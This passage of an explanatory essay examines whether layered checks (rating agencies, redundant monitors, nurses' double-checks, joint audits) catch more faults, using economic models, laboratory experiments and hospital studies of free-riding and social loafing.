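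The Levin-Coburn inquiry, conducted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put more weight on competition. It found that the drive for market share and pressure from the banks had affected ratings at Moody's and S&P, which also had weak models and too few staff. The agencies could have afforded to hire more people, since the three agencies' combined revenue rose from $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007. Accurate ratings would have discouraged investors, slowed the production of new securities and reduced the agencies' profits. The inquiry subpoenaed hundreds of thousands of documents, so its account does not depend only on the agencies' own statements. However, it could not observe how the agencies would have rated the same securities if someone else had paid them, so experiments that vary who pays the checker test the effect of the conflict of interest more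 directly.

Most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies, and each agency collected a fee. The Commission observed that their views "tended to be in sync". The agencies relied on loan data that none of them had checked.

### Ratings that took other ratings as their input

To rate a CDO, an agency had to estimate how likely each tranche in the pool was to fail, and how likely the tranches were to fail together. The agencies generally based the first estimate on the tranche's existing rating, without re-examining the mortgages. Any error in the original rating therefore carried over into the CDO's rating and could grow.

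In a simplified example, a CDO holds ten BBB tranches, and its AAA investors lose money only if at least four of those tranches fail.

| Chance that each BBB tranche fails | AAA investors' risk if failures are independent | AAA investors' risk if all ten fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as rated | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20%, the true figure | 12% | 20% |

The first rating was wrong by a factor of four. Even if the agency is right that the tranches fail independently, the risk to the AAA investors is more than a hundred times what it estimated. If the agency is also wrong about independence, the risk rises to 20%, or about two hundred times the estimate. Repackaging the CDO's lower tranches into another CDO repeats the problem.

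The tranches were weaker than their ratings implied, and they performed alike because the same kinds of loans backed them. Good loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another, but subprime borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. The additional ratings had made the tranches look diversified without adding any information about the borrowers.

### Ratings written into law

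Partnoy argues that many investors kept using the agencies' ratings, despite the thin work behind them, for regulatory reasons rather than for information. Laws and regulations allowed certain institutions to hold a security only if its rating was high enough, or treated them more favourably if it was. Partnoy calls a rating used in this way a "regulatory license". A pension fund that may buy only investment-grade bonds needs the rating even if its managers think the agency careless, and a bank that wants to sell to the fund must obtain it. An agency can therefore keep its customers even if it loses its reputation for accuracy.

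The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in its Levin-Coburn inquiry, similarly concluded that legal requirements had increased demand for investment-grade ratings and put pressure on the agencies to award top grades, because regulated institutions could not buy the products without them. The rules also made errors more costly to correct. When the agencies downgraded mortgage securities in huge numbers in 2007 and 2008, some institutions had to sell securities they were no longer allowed to hold. The subcommittee called the downgrades perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the crisis. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules.

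Partnoy's point helps explain why the agencies could keep selling poor ratings, but it is less help in explaining why these ratings were poor. Similar rules guaranteed a market for corporate bond ratings, which reportedly held up much better. The new products were unusually easy to misrate. A corporate bond comes from a company with a history, whereas a bank could keep adjusting a CDO until it got the rating it wanted. Eggert testified that banks worked out how the agencies' systems operated and then assembled the riskiest pool that would still pass.

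### The defence that everyone misjudged house prices

The agencies explained the failure more simply, as a mistaken belief about housing that many others shared. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* quotes a statement in which S&P regretted that it, "like many others", had not foreseen how fast and how far the housing market would fall. S&P also denied that its downgrades had caused the deterioration they reflected. On this view, a diligent agency with no conflict of interest would have made the same mistake.

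Much of the record supports this. A presentation to Federal Reserve policymakers during the boom concluded that the mortgage system "might bend but will likely not break". Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest CDO tranches and suffered some of the greatest losses, which suggests that not everyone involved knew the ratings were false. Three Commission members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, pointed out in their dissent from its report that house prices had also soared in countries such as Britain, Spain and Australia. They noted that financial firms had failed in Europe as well, often under stricter regulation, so an account that blames only American institutions is incomplete.

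Not everyone shared this belief. The chief economist of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation warned of a possible "credit-induced boom" in housing. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that analysts inside Moody's and S&P knew of lax lending and poor-quality loans. A mistaken forecast of house prices also cannot explain why the agencies did not check the loan data.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, distinguished errors in a rating model from leniency in applying it. For 916 CDOs, they compared how much of each deal a leading agency's main model would support as AAA with how much the agency approved. The agency frequently approved more AAA than the model supported, which a false assumption in the model would not by itself explain. It made the largest upward adjustments where the model supported the least AAA, a pattern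 that would bring the AAA portion of weak deals closer to the size that banks wanted to sell.

Griffin and Tang found that likely good reasons for an agency to depart from its model, such as confidence in a CDO's manager, explained little of the adjustment. They also found that CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. If the adjustments had reflected sound judgement, those deals should not have done worse. Cox's statement that agencies sometimes deviated from their models under pressure of work is consistent with this.

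The study covers one agency and cannot establish what its analysts intended. Overworked staff who copied the terms of earlier deals might have made similar adjustments without trying to please a client. Strict use of the model would not have made the ratings reliable either, because its assumptions about house prices and simultaneous failures were wrong. These shared errors probably explain why so many AAA securities failed at once, but they do not explain why the agency was most generous to the deals its own model rated worst.

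## Economic models of several checkers

The inquiries could establish what Moody's and S&P did, but not how closely Moody's would have examined a mortgage security if no other agency had been rating it. Economists study this kind of question by specifying what a checker gains and loses from working harder, then calculating how much effort a self-interested checker would choose as others join. Small changes in the assumptions can determine whether the checker works more or less when others join.

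### How much effort each checker chooses

Suppose a product has a serious fault. Each checker picks a probability e of detecting it, from 0 (no check) to 1 (certain detection), without seeing what the others do. Choosing e costs the checker (k/2)e², where k measures how expensive checking is. If every checker misses the fault, each loses B, which could include fines, lawsuits and lost clients. If faults are rare, B can instead be that loss multiplied by the probability of a fault, without changing the algebra.

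Let k = 2B, so that effort costs Be². Thoroughness then becomes steadily more expensive. Raising e from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.01B, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 0.17B. A checker raises e until a small increase costs as much as it saves, and that cost is 2Be per unit of e.

A lone checker saves B per unit of e because every fault it misses gets through. Setting 2Be = B gives e = 0.5, so half of the faults get through.

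With two checkers, one checker's extra effort helps only if the other misses the fault, which happens with probability 1 − e. The saving shrinks to B(1 − e), while the cost stays the same. Setting 2e = 1 − e gives e = 1/3. Each checker misses two-thirds of faults, so 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, of faults get past both.

With three checkers, one checker's effort matters only if both of the others miss the fault, so 2e = (1 − e)². This rearranges to e² − 4e + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is e = 2 − √3, or about 0.27. All three checkers miss 0.73³, or 39%, of faults.

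Extra layers help here, but far less than they would if everyone kept working as hard as the lone checker. In that case, two checkers would miss 25% of faults and three would miss 12.5%.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) analyses a more general model of this kind, in which each team member bears the full punishment if an error gets past everyone. Cheng proved that each member always puts in less effort as the team grows. Whether the team catches more or fewer errors depends on how the cost of effort rises. With the cost formula used here, Cheng's condition means that another checker helps when the existing ones each miss more than about half of errors, and can do harm when they miss fewer.

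If the cost of checking is slightly lower, adding a second checker increases the share of faults missed. At k = 1.5B, a lone checker chooses e = 2/3 and misses 33% of faults, while two checkers each choose 0.4 and together miss 36%. Three checkers together miss 32%, barely better than one alone.

Cheng wrote the model to support Sagan's warning about guards at nuclear sites, but shirking was only one of the reasons in Sagan's article. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes another, that people take more risks when they feel protected. This could cancel the benefit of layers in the worked model. Three checkers together miss 39% of faults, while one alone misses 50%, so if the company responds to the extra checks by letting 28% more faults into its products, about as many will reach the public as before.

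Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake. The crash is consistent with that explanation, but it could also have happened if every reviewer had been diligent and they had all worked from the same wrong drawing.

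### Dividing the blame

So far each checker has lost the full B, as if every firm that approved the product had to pay for the whole loss. Now suppose n checkers split B equally, so each loses only B/n.

Each of two checkers then saves (B/2)(1 − e) per unit of effort. Setting this equal to 2Be gives 4e = 1 − e, so e = 0.2, and both miss 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of faults. For three checkers the condition is 6e = (1 − e)², or e² − 8e + 1 = 0, which gives e = 4 − √15, or about 0.13. About 67% of faults then pass, so three checkers who split the blame catch fewer faults than one checker alone.

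| Number of checkers | Faults missed if effort stays at 0.5 | Faults missed if each loses B | Faults missed if they split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% | 64% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 39% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23% | 69% |

As more checkers join, the share of missed faults keeps falling slowly if each checker bears the full loss, but rises towards about 70% if they split the loss.

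Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, explained why sharing has this effect. He considered a team whose overseer can see only the team's joint output, not how hard each member works. He proved that if the members always divide the whole proceeds among themselves, no way of dividing them will lead everyone to work as hard as would be best for the group.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) explains the reasoning behind the proof. To deter one member from slacking, the overseer must cut that member's pay by at least the value of the effort saved. But the overseer cannot tell who slacked, so everyone's pay must be cut by enough to deter each of them. In a team of three, the cuts must add up to about three times the value of the output lost. Cuts that large are impossible if the members always share exactly what they produce, but possible if someone outside the team can keep the difference,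 for example by paying each member a bonus when output reaches a target and nothing when it falls short. Holmström concluded that firms with owners who are partly separate from the workers have an advantage over partnerships.

The worked model applies the same logic to a missed fault that does harm worth B in total. If the checkers split B, each ignores the part that falls on the others. If each has to pay the full B, they choose the effort that minimizes the sum of the harm and the cost of checking. Three checkers then pay 3B for harm of B, and someone other than the checkers must receive the surplus.

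This also changes how to read the 44% and 39%. If the total harm is B, the checkers' lower effort makes sense, because having each of three people search as hard as one would alone is wasteful. The lower effort becomes a problem when the harm to outsiders is much larger than what the checkers stand to lose, as it was for owners of mortgage securities. Dividing the blame also saves some effort, so two checkers who split B leave society worse off than one checker only if the harm exceeds about 1.2B.

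An alternative to splitting the blame is to put all of it on one checker. In the worked model, a checker who answers for the whole of B chooses 0.5 even if the others do nothing, so 50% of faults pass instead of 64% or 67%. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines when naming a single responsible person solves a free-rider problem. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that nearly the opposite arrangement can work for people who dislike risk. Its "massacre" contract punishes every member except one after a bad result, and this threat can restore full effort in some teams even though the money stays within the team.

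### When one good check is enough and when every check must hold

The worked model assumes that any one checker can catch the fault. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compares this with other ways people's efforts can combine, using the example of a wall that defends a city. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, reliability depends on total effort. If attackers will come over the lowest section, it depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot.

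Under total effort, Varian found that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Each unit of effort costs the same in Varian's model, so adding identical checkers does not change reliability. Best shot leads to the same outcome. Free-riding is milder in the worked model because each further unit of effort costs more than the last, which makes it worthwhile for several checkers to do a little.

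In the weakest-link case, by contrast, no checker can rely on another's effort to make up for its own. Tuch's lawyer and accountant come close to this case if each can see only one part of a deal and a fault in either part is enough to cause a loss. The accountant gains nothing from the lawyer's diligence unless the accountant is diligent too. Varian found that identical checkers, however many there are, can settle on the level of effort that is best for the group. They can also settle on a lower level, since each has no reason to do more than the least careful of the others. If checkers differ, the one that gains least relative to its costs limits the effort of the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include someone careless.

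The appropriate legal rule also differs. Under total effort, the law can place all liability on the party that can reduce the risk at the lowest cost. When the outcome depends on the weakest link, Varian shows that making parties pay regardless of how careful they were will not generally produce the right effort. A court has to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

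It is often unclear whether real checkers replace or complement one another's work. In *The Theory of Auditing Economics*, a review of theoretical research, Ye (2023) notes that economists still lack a coherent account of how far audit committees, internal auditors and external auditors do either. The main worry is free-riding if they replace one another's work, and the worst-performing checker if they complement it.

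### Pairing a big audit firm with a small one

In a joint audit, two firms examine one company and sign one opinion. If the firms choose how much evidence to gather, each may leave some of the work to the other. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) points out that the usual argument for joint audits takes the amount of evidence as given. According to that argument, a second piece of evidence cannot hurt because an auditor can always ignore it.

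Deng and colleagues compared an audit by one big firm with joint audits by two big firms and by a big firm and a small one. The mixed pair mattered most for policy because the European Commission was considering a rule that would have required large companies to hire at least one firm from outside the Big Four, the largest audit networks. The model assumes that a big firm can obtain precise evidence more cheaply than a small one and bears more of the cost of an error, since it has more to lose from lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

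| Who audits | Precision of the evidence, compared with one big firm | Fees, compared with one big firm |
|---|---|---|
| Two big firms | The same | Lower |
| One big and one small firm | Lower | Lower if the small firm is nearly as efficient and the big firm bears most of the cost of an error |

The result for two big firms resembles Varian's finding that adding identical contributors does not increase total effort. In the mixed pair, the small firm has reason to do less because evidence costs it more and an error costs it less. Together, the two firms gather less precise evidence than the big firm would alone. A client might also pay less for this weaker audit and mistake the saving for efficiency.

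These results leave out any fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could make a joint audit more expensive. The model also focuses on evidence, whereas some regulators favour joint audits because a second firm may make it harder for a client to pressure the first. *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality* (Bleibtreu and Stefani, 2021) reviews theoretical work on joint audits and other audit rules and finds that their effects vary with the auditor, the client and the legal environment. Studies of real joint audits have also produced mixed results.

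### Sensible reviewers who copy earlier ones

Layered review can fail even when every reviewer works hard and wants the right answer. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and several reviewers test it in turn. Each test is right 70% of the time. Reviewers see earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. Each reviewer passes the product if they think it is more likely safe than not, and follows their own test if the odds are even.

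The first reviewer's test comes out well. The odds of safety are now 7 to 3, and the reviewer passes the product.

The second reviewer sees that verdict and also gets a good test result, which raises the odds to 49 to 9. A bad result would have returned the odds to even, and the second reviewer would have rejected the product. Anyone watching can therefore tell from the second approval that both tests came out well.

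The product fails the third reviewer's test. Given the two earlier passes, the chance that it was safe was 49 in 58, or about 84%. A failing result is 7/3 times as likely for an unsafe product as for a safe one, so the odds of safety fall from 49:9 to 21:9, or 7:3. The product is still 70% likely to be safe, so the third reviewer should pass it.

A fourth reviewer knows that the third would have passed the product whatever their own test showed. The third verdict therefore adds no information, so the fourth reviewer is in the same position as the third and will also pass the product, as will everyone who follows. Economists call this an information cascade. Ten passes in a row then reflect the results of only two tests, though they look like strong evidence to an outsider.

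If any reviewer can block the product, copying lets more unsafe products through. When three reviewers each follow their own test, an unsafe product gets past all of them 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). When the third copies the first two, the figure rises to 9%, and adding more reviewers after that doesn't reduce it. Copying also helps safe products, 49% of which get through instead of 34%.

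Demanding more confidence from every reviewer does not solve the problem. A reviewer who had to be 75% sure would refuse to pass the product if two earlier reviewers had passed it but their own test failed. But the first reviewer would also have to refuse, even after a good test, because one good test makes safety only 70% likely. Publishing the test results along with the verdicts works better. The third reviewer would still pass the product, but the fourth could take the failed test into account. A more accurate test can also break the cascade. If the third reviewer's test were right 90% of the time, a failure would cut the chance of safety to 38%, and the reviewer should reject the product.

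Most of Enron's checkers do not fit this model well, because they had no test results of their own to disregard. Moody's and Fitch fit it better. Neither understood exactly which deals footnote 16 described. That was a mild warning, but both kept their ratings on Enron, whose auditor had approved the accounts.

### The case for an extra monitor

A second checker can be valuable when the danger is bribery or favouritism rather than laziness. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Kofman and Lawarrée modelled shareholders who rely on auditors to report on a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, whereas external auditors are expensive but do not collude. The best contract may involve sending in the external auditors at random. In the model, harsher penalties make collusion more expensive for shareholders to prevent, because a manager who stands to lose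 more from an honest report will offer a larger bribe.

This case for outside auditors assumes they are honest, which Andersen's work for Enron makes hard to take for granted. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) showed that even if every available auditor would take a bribe, an owner could set two auditors against each other.

Suppose a manager can gain 100 by hiding something. With one auditor, the owner would have to offer 100 for an honest report to be sure of beating the manager's bribe, and would gain nothing from the audit. With two auditors, the manager has to bribe both and can afford only 50 each. The owner announces that if their reports differ, the honest auditor will receive 60 and the dishonest one will suffer a punishment equivalent to losing 60.

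| One auditor's choice | If the other is honest | If the other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0 | 60 |
| Take the bribe and lie | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

Each auditor earns more by being honest, whatever the other does, so both report the truth. The owner never has to pay the reward but still has to pay for a second auditor.

The arrangement breaks down if the auditors can talk to each other and agree to lie, and Kofman and Lawarrée add that collusion is more likely if the same parties meet repeatedly. Audit firms and rating agencies often deal with the same clients for years. Kofman and Lawarrée's model also assumes that auditing takes no effort and that an auditor always discovers the truth and evidence to prove it, which rules out free-riding. In Cheng's model, monitors can be lazy but never corrupt. The two models therefore do not contradict each other, and a second auditor might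 discourage bribes while giving both auditors a reason to look less closely.

Extra people can also make safer procedures possible. Bunn notes that a larger guard force can require two people to be present for any task in which a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. A traitor also does less damage in a larger group. If one of five guards facing three attackers changes sides, the defence is in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards should make little difference. But an organisation that adds guards in a hurry may overwork the existing ones, or shorten training and background checks. A model that treats all checkers as identical leaves out all of these effects.

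### Assumptions that change the answer

The order of checking matters because the first checker may be able to leave the work to the next. In the earlier model, two checkers each lose B if the fault gets through. If the second can see how hard the first worked, the second's best response to effort e₁ is (1 − e₁)/2. The first checker's expected loss, including the cost of effort, is then B/2 + Be₁²/2, which is lowest when e₁ = 0. The first checker therefore does nothing, the second works as hard as a lone checker would, and half of faults pass.

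Varian proved a similar result for total effort. Letting people act in turn never makes the system more reliable than having them act at once, and may make it less reliable. For the most reliable system, Varian recommends that the party with the least to gain relative to its costs go first. Acting in turn can lower reliability only if the second checker can see the first one's effort. If that effort is hidden, the first checker cannot push work onto the second by doing less, and the result is the same as when both act at once.

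Visible effort has the opposite effect when an overseer sees it. Suppose a regulator can observe effort and requires 0.5 from each of the two checkers. Each would be tempted to drop to 0.25 but would save only about 0.06B, so a small fine would be enough to keep both at 0.5 and cut the share of faults that pass to 25%. A regulator that can't observe effort must wait for a disaster and then impose far larger penalties on everyone who missed the fault.

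| Arrangement for two checkers, with k = 2B | Faults that pass |
|---|---|
| A regulator sees their effort and fines either one for choosing less than 0.5 | 25% |
| Each loses B, and neither sees the other's effort | 44% |
| Each loses B, and the second sees how hard the first worked | 50% |
| One loses B, and the other loses nothing | 50% |
| They split B | 64% |

The checkers have the same skills and cost of effort in every row. In practice, a regulator can more easily count the files a checker opened than judge how carefully it read them. A fine based on the count could lead checkers to open many files with little scrutiny. Separate penalties also require someone to work out afterwards which checker should have caught the fault, which is difficult if each can point to another's approval.

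## Laboratory and hospital studies of double-checking

In the economic models, checkers relax because they calculate that it benefits them. Psychologists have measured whether, and how much, people actually relax. They call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Unlike the free-rider in a model, a person who loafs may not be aware of it.

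### Monitoring a machine alongside a partner

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from researchers at the Technical University of Berlin. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues, who compared people monitoring an automated process alone with people who believed that a crewmate was monitoring it too. The second group checked the process significantly less often and was more likely to miss a failure. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same pattern with 46 participants. Neither study compared the pair's combined work with that of one person.

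In the 2016 experiment, 36 participants, nearly all students, ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored a system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click open two readings, such as temperature and pressure, and the researchers counted how often people opened both. Some participants worked alone. The others knew that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

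Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while those with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Two partners together covered 125, but the difference from 112 was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The machine never failed during the session, so the results show how much effort people put into checking, not how many faults they would miss.

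*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which participants looked for deliberately introduced failures. Participants with a partner found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's.

After a loss of that size, the benefit of adding a second person depends on how many failures one person finds alone. Suppose each partner finds 25% fewer failures than they would alone, and the partners' misses are independent. If a lone monitor finds 89% of failures, each partner finds 67%, and together they find 89%, so the second person adds nothing. But if a lone monitor finds only half, each partner finds 37.5% and together they find 61%. A second checker who relaxes this much could therefore still help catch a fraud that most checkers would miss.

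### Checking after someone else

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first person made almost no errors checked less often over time. They also missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. This fits the prediction that second checkers reduce their effort when they can see the first contributing more.

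The 2023 experiment replaced the first person with a robot. Participants searched 320 images of circuit boards for 96 defects, such as scratches and soldering faults, and the researchers analysed the results of 42 people. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects, although the researchers had prepared the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session but omitted five defects in the last quarter.

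The images were blurred except for a small window that participants moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people uncovered and how long they took. The groups did not differ on either measure. Both uncovered roughly 90% of each board, and both said they had worked hard. But of the five unmarked defects, people working after the robot found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2. The first group missed 34% of these defects and the second missed 15%. The evidence for this difference is not strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which can detect only a loss, and a two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.07.

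The researchers suspect that people kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they found. If so, the number of files opened or hours worked might not show the decline at all.

The robot and the person together still did much better than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the person added about three more, or 98% in total if nobody removed a correct mark. People working alone found about 80%. However, the loss was among the defects that the first check had missed, which are the ones a second check is meant to catch.

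### Making each person's work traceable

People loaf less when they expect someone to look at their individual results. In the 2013 experiment, a third group also had partners but knew that the researchers would track each person's monitoring and report it back afterwards. Checking dropped less in this group. In the 2018 experiments, participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, so pairs did better than one person. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, had earlier found in an error-checking task that a second checker can make accountability clearer or less clear, depending on the arrangement. People who felt accountable spent longer on the task and were more accurate.

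In the 2013 and 2016 experiments, the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so they can attribute the drop in effort to the belief that someone else was checking. The circuit-board experiment is weaker evidence for this because the researchers advertised its two conditions as separate studies, and the people who signed up to work with a robot may have differed from the others. None of these experiments can show how an audit partner would behave. Participants in the 2016 experiment received €15 or course credit, and they had no client who could dismiss them, no lawsuit to fear and no professional career at stake. Fear of liability might keep a professional attentive, while a large fee might encourage leniency, which a count of clicks would not reveal. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch also think that laboratories may understate loafing, since participants assume that someone is observing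 them.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Double-checking can be studied in hospitals, where the staff are trained and mistakes have real consequences. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and examines the medicine without hearing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse gives away some of the answer, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams of morphine", and the second nurse then tends to look for agreement. Pfeiffer (2020) points out that "double-checking" covers many procedures, including having one nurse read the prescription aloud while the other compares it with the label.

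The largest of these studies took place in a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an article arguing against mandatory double checks, summarises the findings. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, so many errors were minor.

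Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and barred nurses from sharing details before or during the check. Nurses did an independent check for 36 doses (1%), a primed check for 93%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest. A record of two nurses' signatures would have suggested near-perfect compliance.

| Doses in the Sydney hospital | Errors per 100 doses with a second check | Errors per 100 doses without a complete second check |
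|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 72 | 71 |
| Double check optional | 29 | 37 |

Where policy required a second check, completing it made no detectable difference to the odds of an error. About 99% of the completed checks in that row were primed, and the 36 independent checks were too few to calculate a separate error rate. The result is also less precise than it looks, because only 231 doses lacked a complete check. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the data are compatible with odds of an error between 35% lower and 21% higher when the check was completed.

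Nurses who double-checked when they did not have to made fewer errors, even though nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure of something. A colleague who knows there is a specific doubt may look harder than one doing a routine check. But these checks were not randomly assigned, and nurses also chose them more often when they were not multitasking, so the second check may not explain all of the difference in errors.

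### Whether independence helps

A randomised trial that Westbrook and others published in March 2026 compared single checks with properly independent double checks, which the ward study could not do. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through simulations with deliberate medication errors. Each pair used both methods, in random order. Nurses found 66% of the errors with single checks and 78% with independent double checks.

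Only experienced nurses benefited, finding 63% of errors with single checks and 83% with double checks. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73% with single checks and 67% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. They also showed the clearest loafing, finding 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Westbrook's article says that nurses working in pairs were 10% less likely to detect errors, but that figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, and the pairs as a whole found more errors than nurses checking alone.

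An earlier trial of 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses was more favourable to double-checking. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that it caught more errors in a simulation, although many still got through. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives the detection rates, which can be compared with the rate expected if two people each worked as hard as one person alone and missed errors independently.

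| Study and task | One person | Two people | Two people at full effort, with independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues, diagnoses fully checked | 78% | 87% | 95% |
| 2026 nurse trial, all planted errors | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |

In the first two rows, the second person produced about half the gain expected from a checker who worked independently and with full effort. Loafing may not explain the whole shortfall, because an error that is hard for one nurse to spot is probably hard for another. The pairs in the 2018 trial did better than the calculation predicts, but the numbers are tiny. Seven of 21 pairs caught the wrong dose with a double check, compared with two of 22 with a single check. In some pairs that failed, the first nurse had raised a concern and the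 second had offered false reassurance.

ECRI supports selective use of independent checks. It calculates that adding a second check can reduce an error rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200, which requires that check to catch 95% of errors. If it catches 66%, as single checks did in the 2026 trial, the rate falls only to about 1 in 30.

Independent checking also helped outside medicine. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. An outside AI evaluator who sees a developer's own results first is more like the primed nurse than these independent checkers. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues) suggests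 that people may similarly stop thinking critically when an AI system gives them a recommendation, but the paper is a conceptual review, not an experiment.

### The dispute over mandatory checks

Reviewers of this research disagree about what hospitals should do. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replied that none of the seven relevant studies had found single checks to be better. Both can be true because several of the studies were small or weak.

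McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found nine studies from outside healthcare for their review, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*. The tasks ranged from aviation to proofreading, and two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the studies. Three of the nine concerned chemical manufacturing, the setting of the Berlin simulations, so the review may partly repeat the evidence from those simulations.

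Some hospitals have begun to drop the requirement. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. Other changes on the unit could have hidden a small effect. In the Sydney study, each second check took the checking nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, so even a check that prevents some errors may do patients less good than the care the nurse could have given in that time. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Lawton and Fylan, 2026) describes a feasibility study planned in Britain of removing unnecessary double checks, which could lead to a randomised trial.

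## Studies of companies audited by two firms

For 75 years, until 2005, Denmark required listed companies to have two audit firms. France still does, and some Swedish companies hire a second firm by choice. Researchers have used all three countries to study joint audits. Unlike the students in the Berlin simulations, these auditors have a paying client and a reputation to protect.

### How two firms share the work

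In a joint audit, two firms plan the work together, divide it, review each other's part and sign one report. According to Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013), in *Joint Audit*, the firms are jointly liable for that report, so either may have to pay for the other's mistake. A joint audit differs from a double audit, in which each firm does all of the work.

Under French rules, both firms separately assess the risk of error and look for figures that seem out of line, according to *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a review for the Dutch finance ministry (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021). But they divide the detailed testing, such as checking individual invoices, and then review each other's work. So for most invoices, the second check is a review of the other firm's completed work, which is closer to a nurse's primed check than to an independent one.

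A second firm may also do very little. Danish law did not say how to split the work, and one firm did at least 80% of it at half of the companies in a 2002 sample. France's audit regulator presumes that a 60–40 split is balanced and never accepts 90–10. In France, the two auditors were not always independent of each other. A 1993 report found that they belonged to the same network at 20 of the 100 largest French companies, and the profession then banned such arrangements.

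### How researchers judge an audit from outside

Outsiders cannot see how carefully an auditor worked, so most studies look for signs of manipulation in the accounts that the auditor approved. Managers can inflate profit by exaggerating accruals, the part of profit that the company has not yet received in cash and may never receive. For example, a company records a sale when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays months later. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be and call the rest abnormal.

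Suppose a company had €100 million in sales last year and €20 million in working capital, which is roughly its stock and unpaid customer bills minus what it owes suppliers. This year its sales rise to €110 million. One common formula assumes that working capital will grow in proportion, to €22 million. If it grows to €27 million, the abnormal part is €5 million. That could come from invented sales or from a large, genuine order that the company delivered in December.

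### Results from Sweden, Denmark and France

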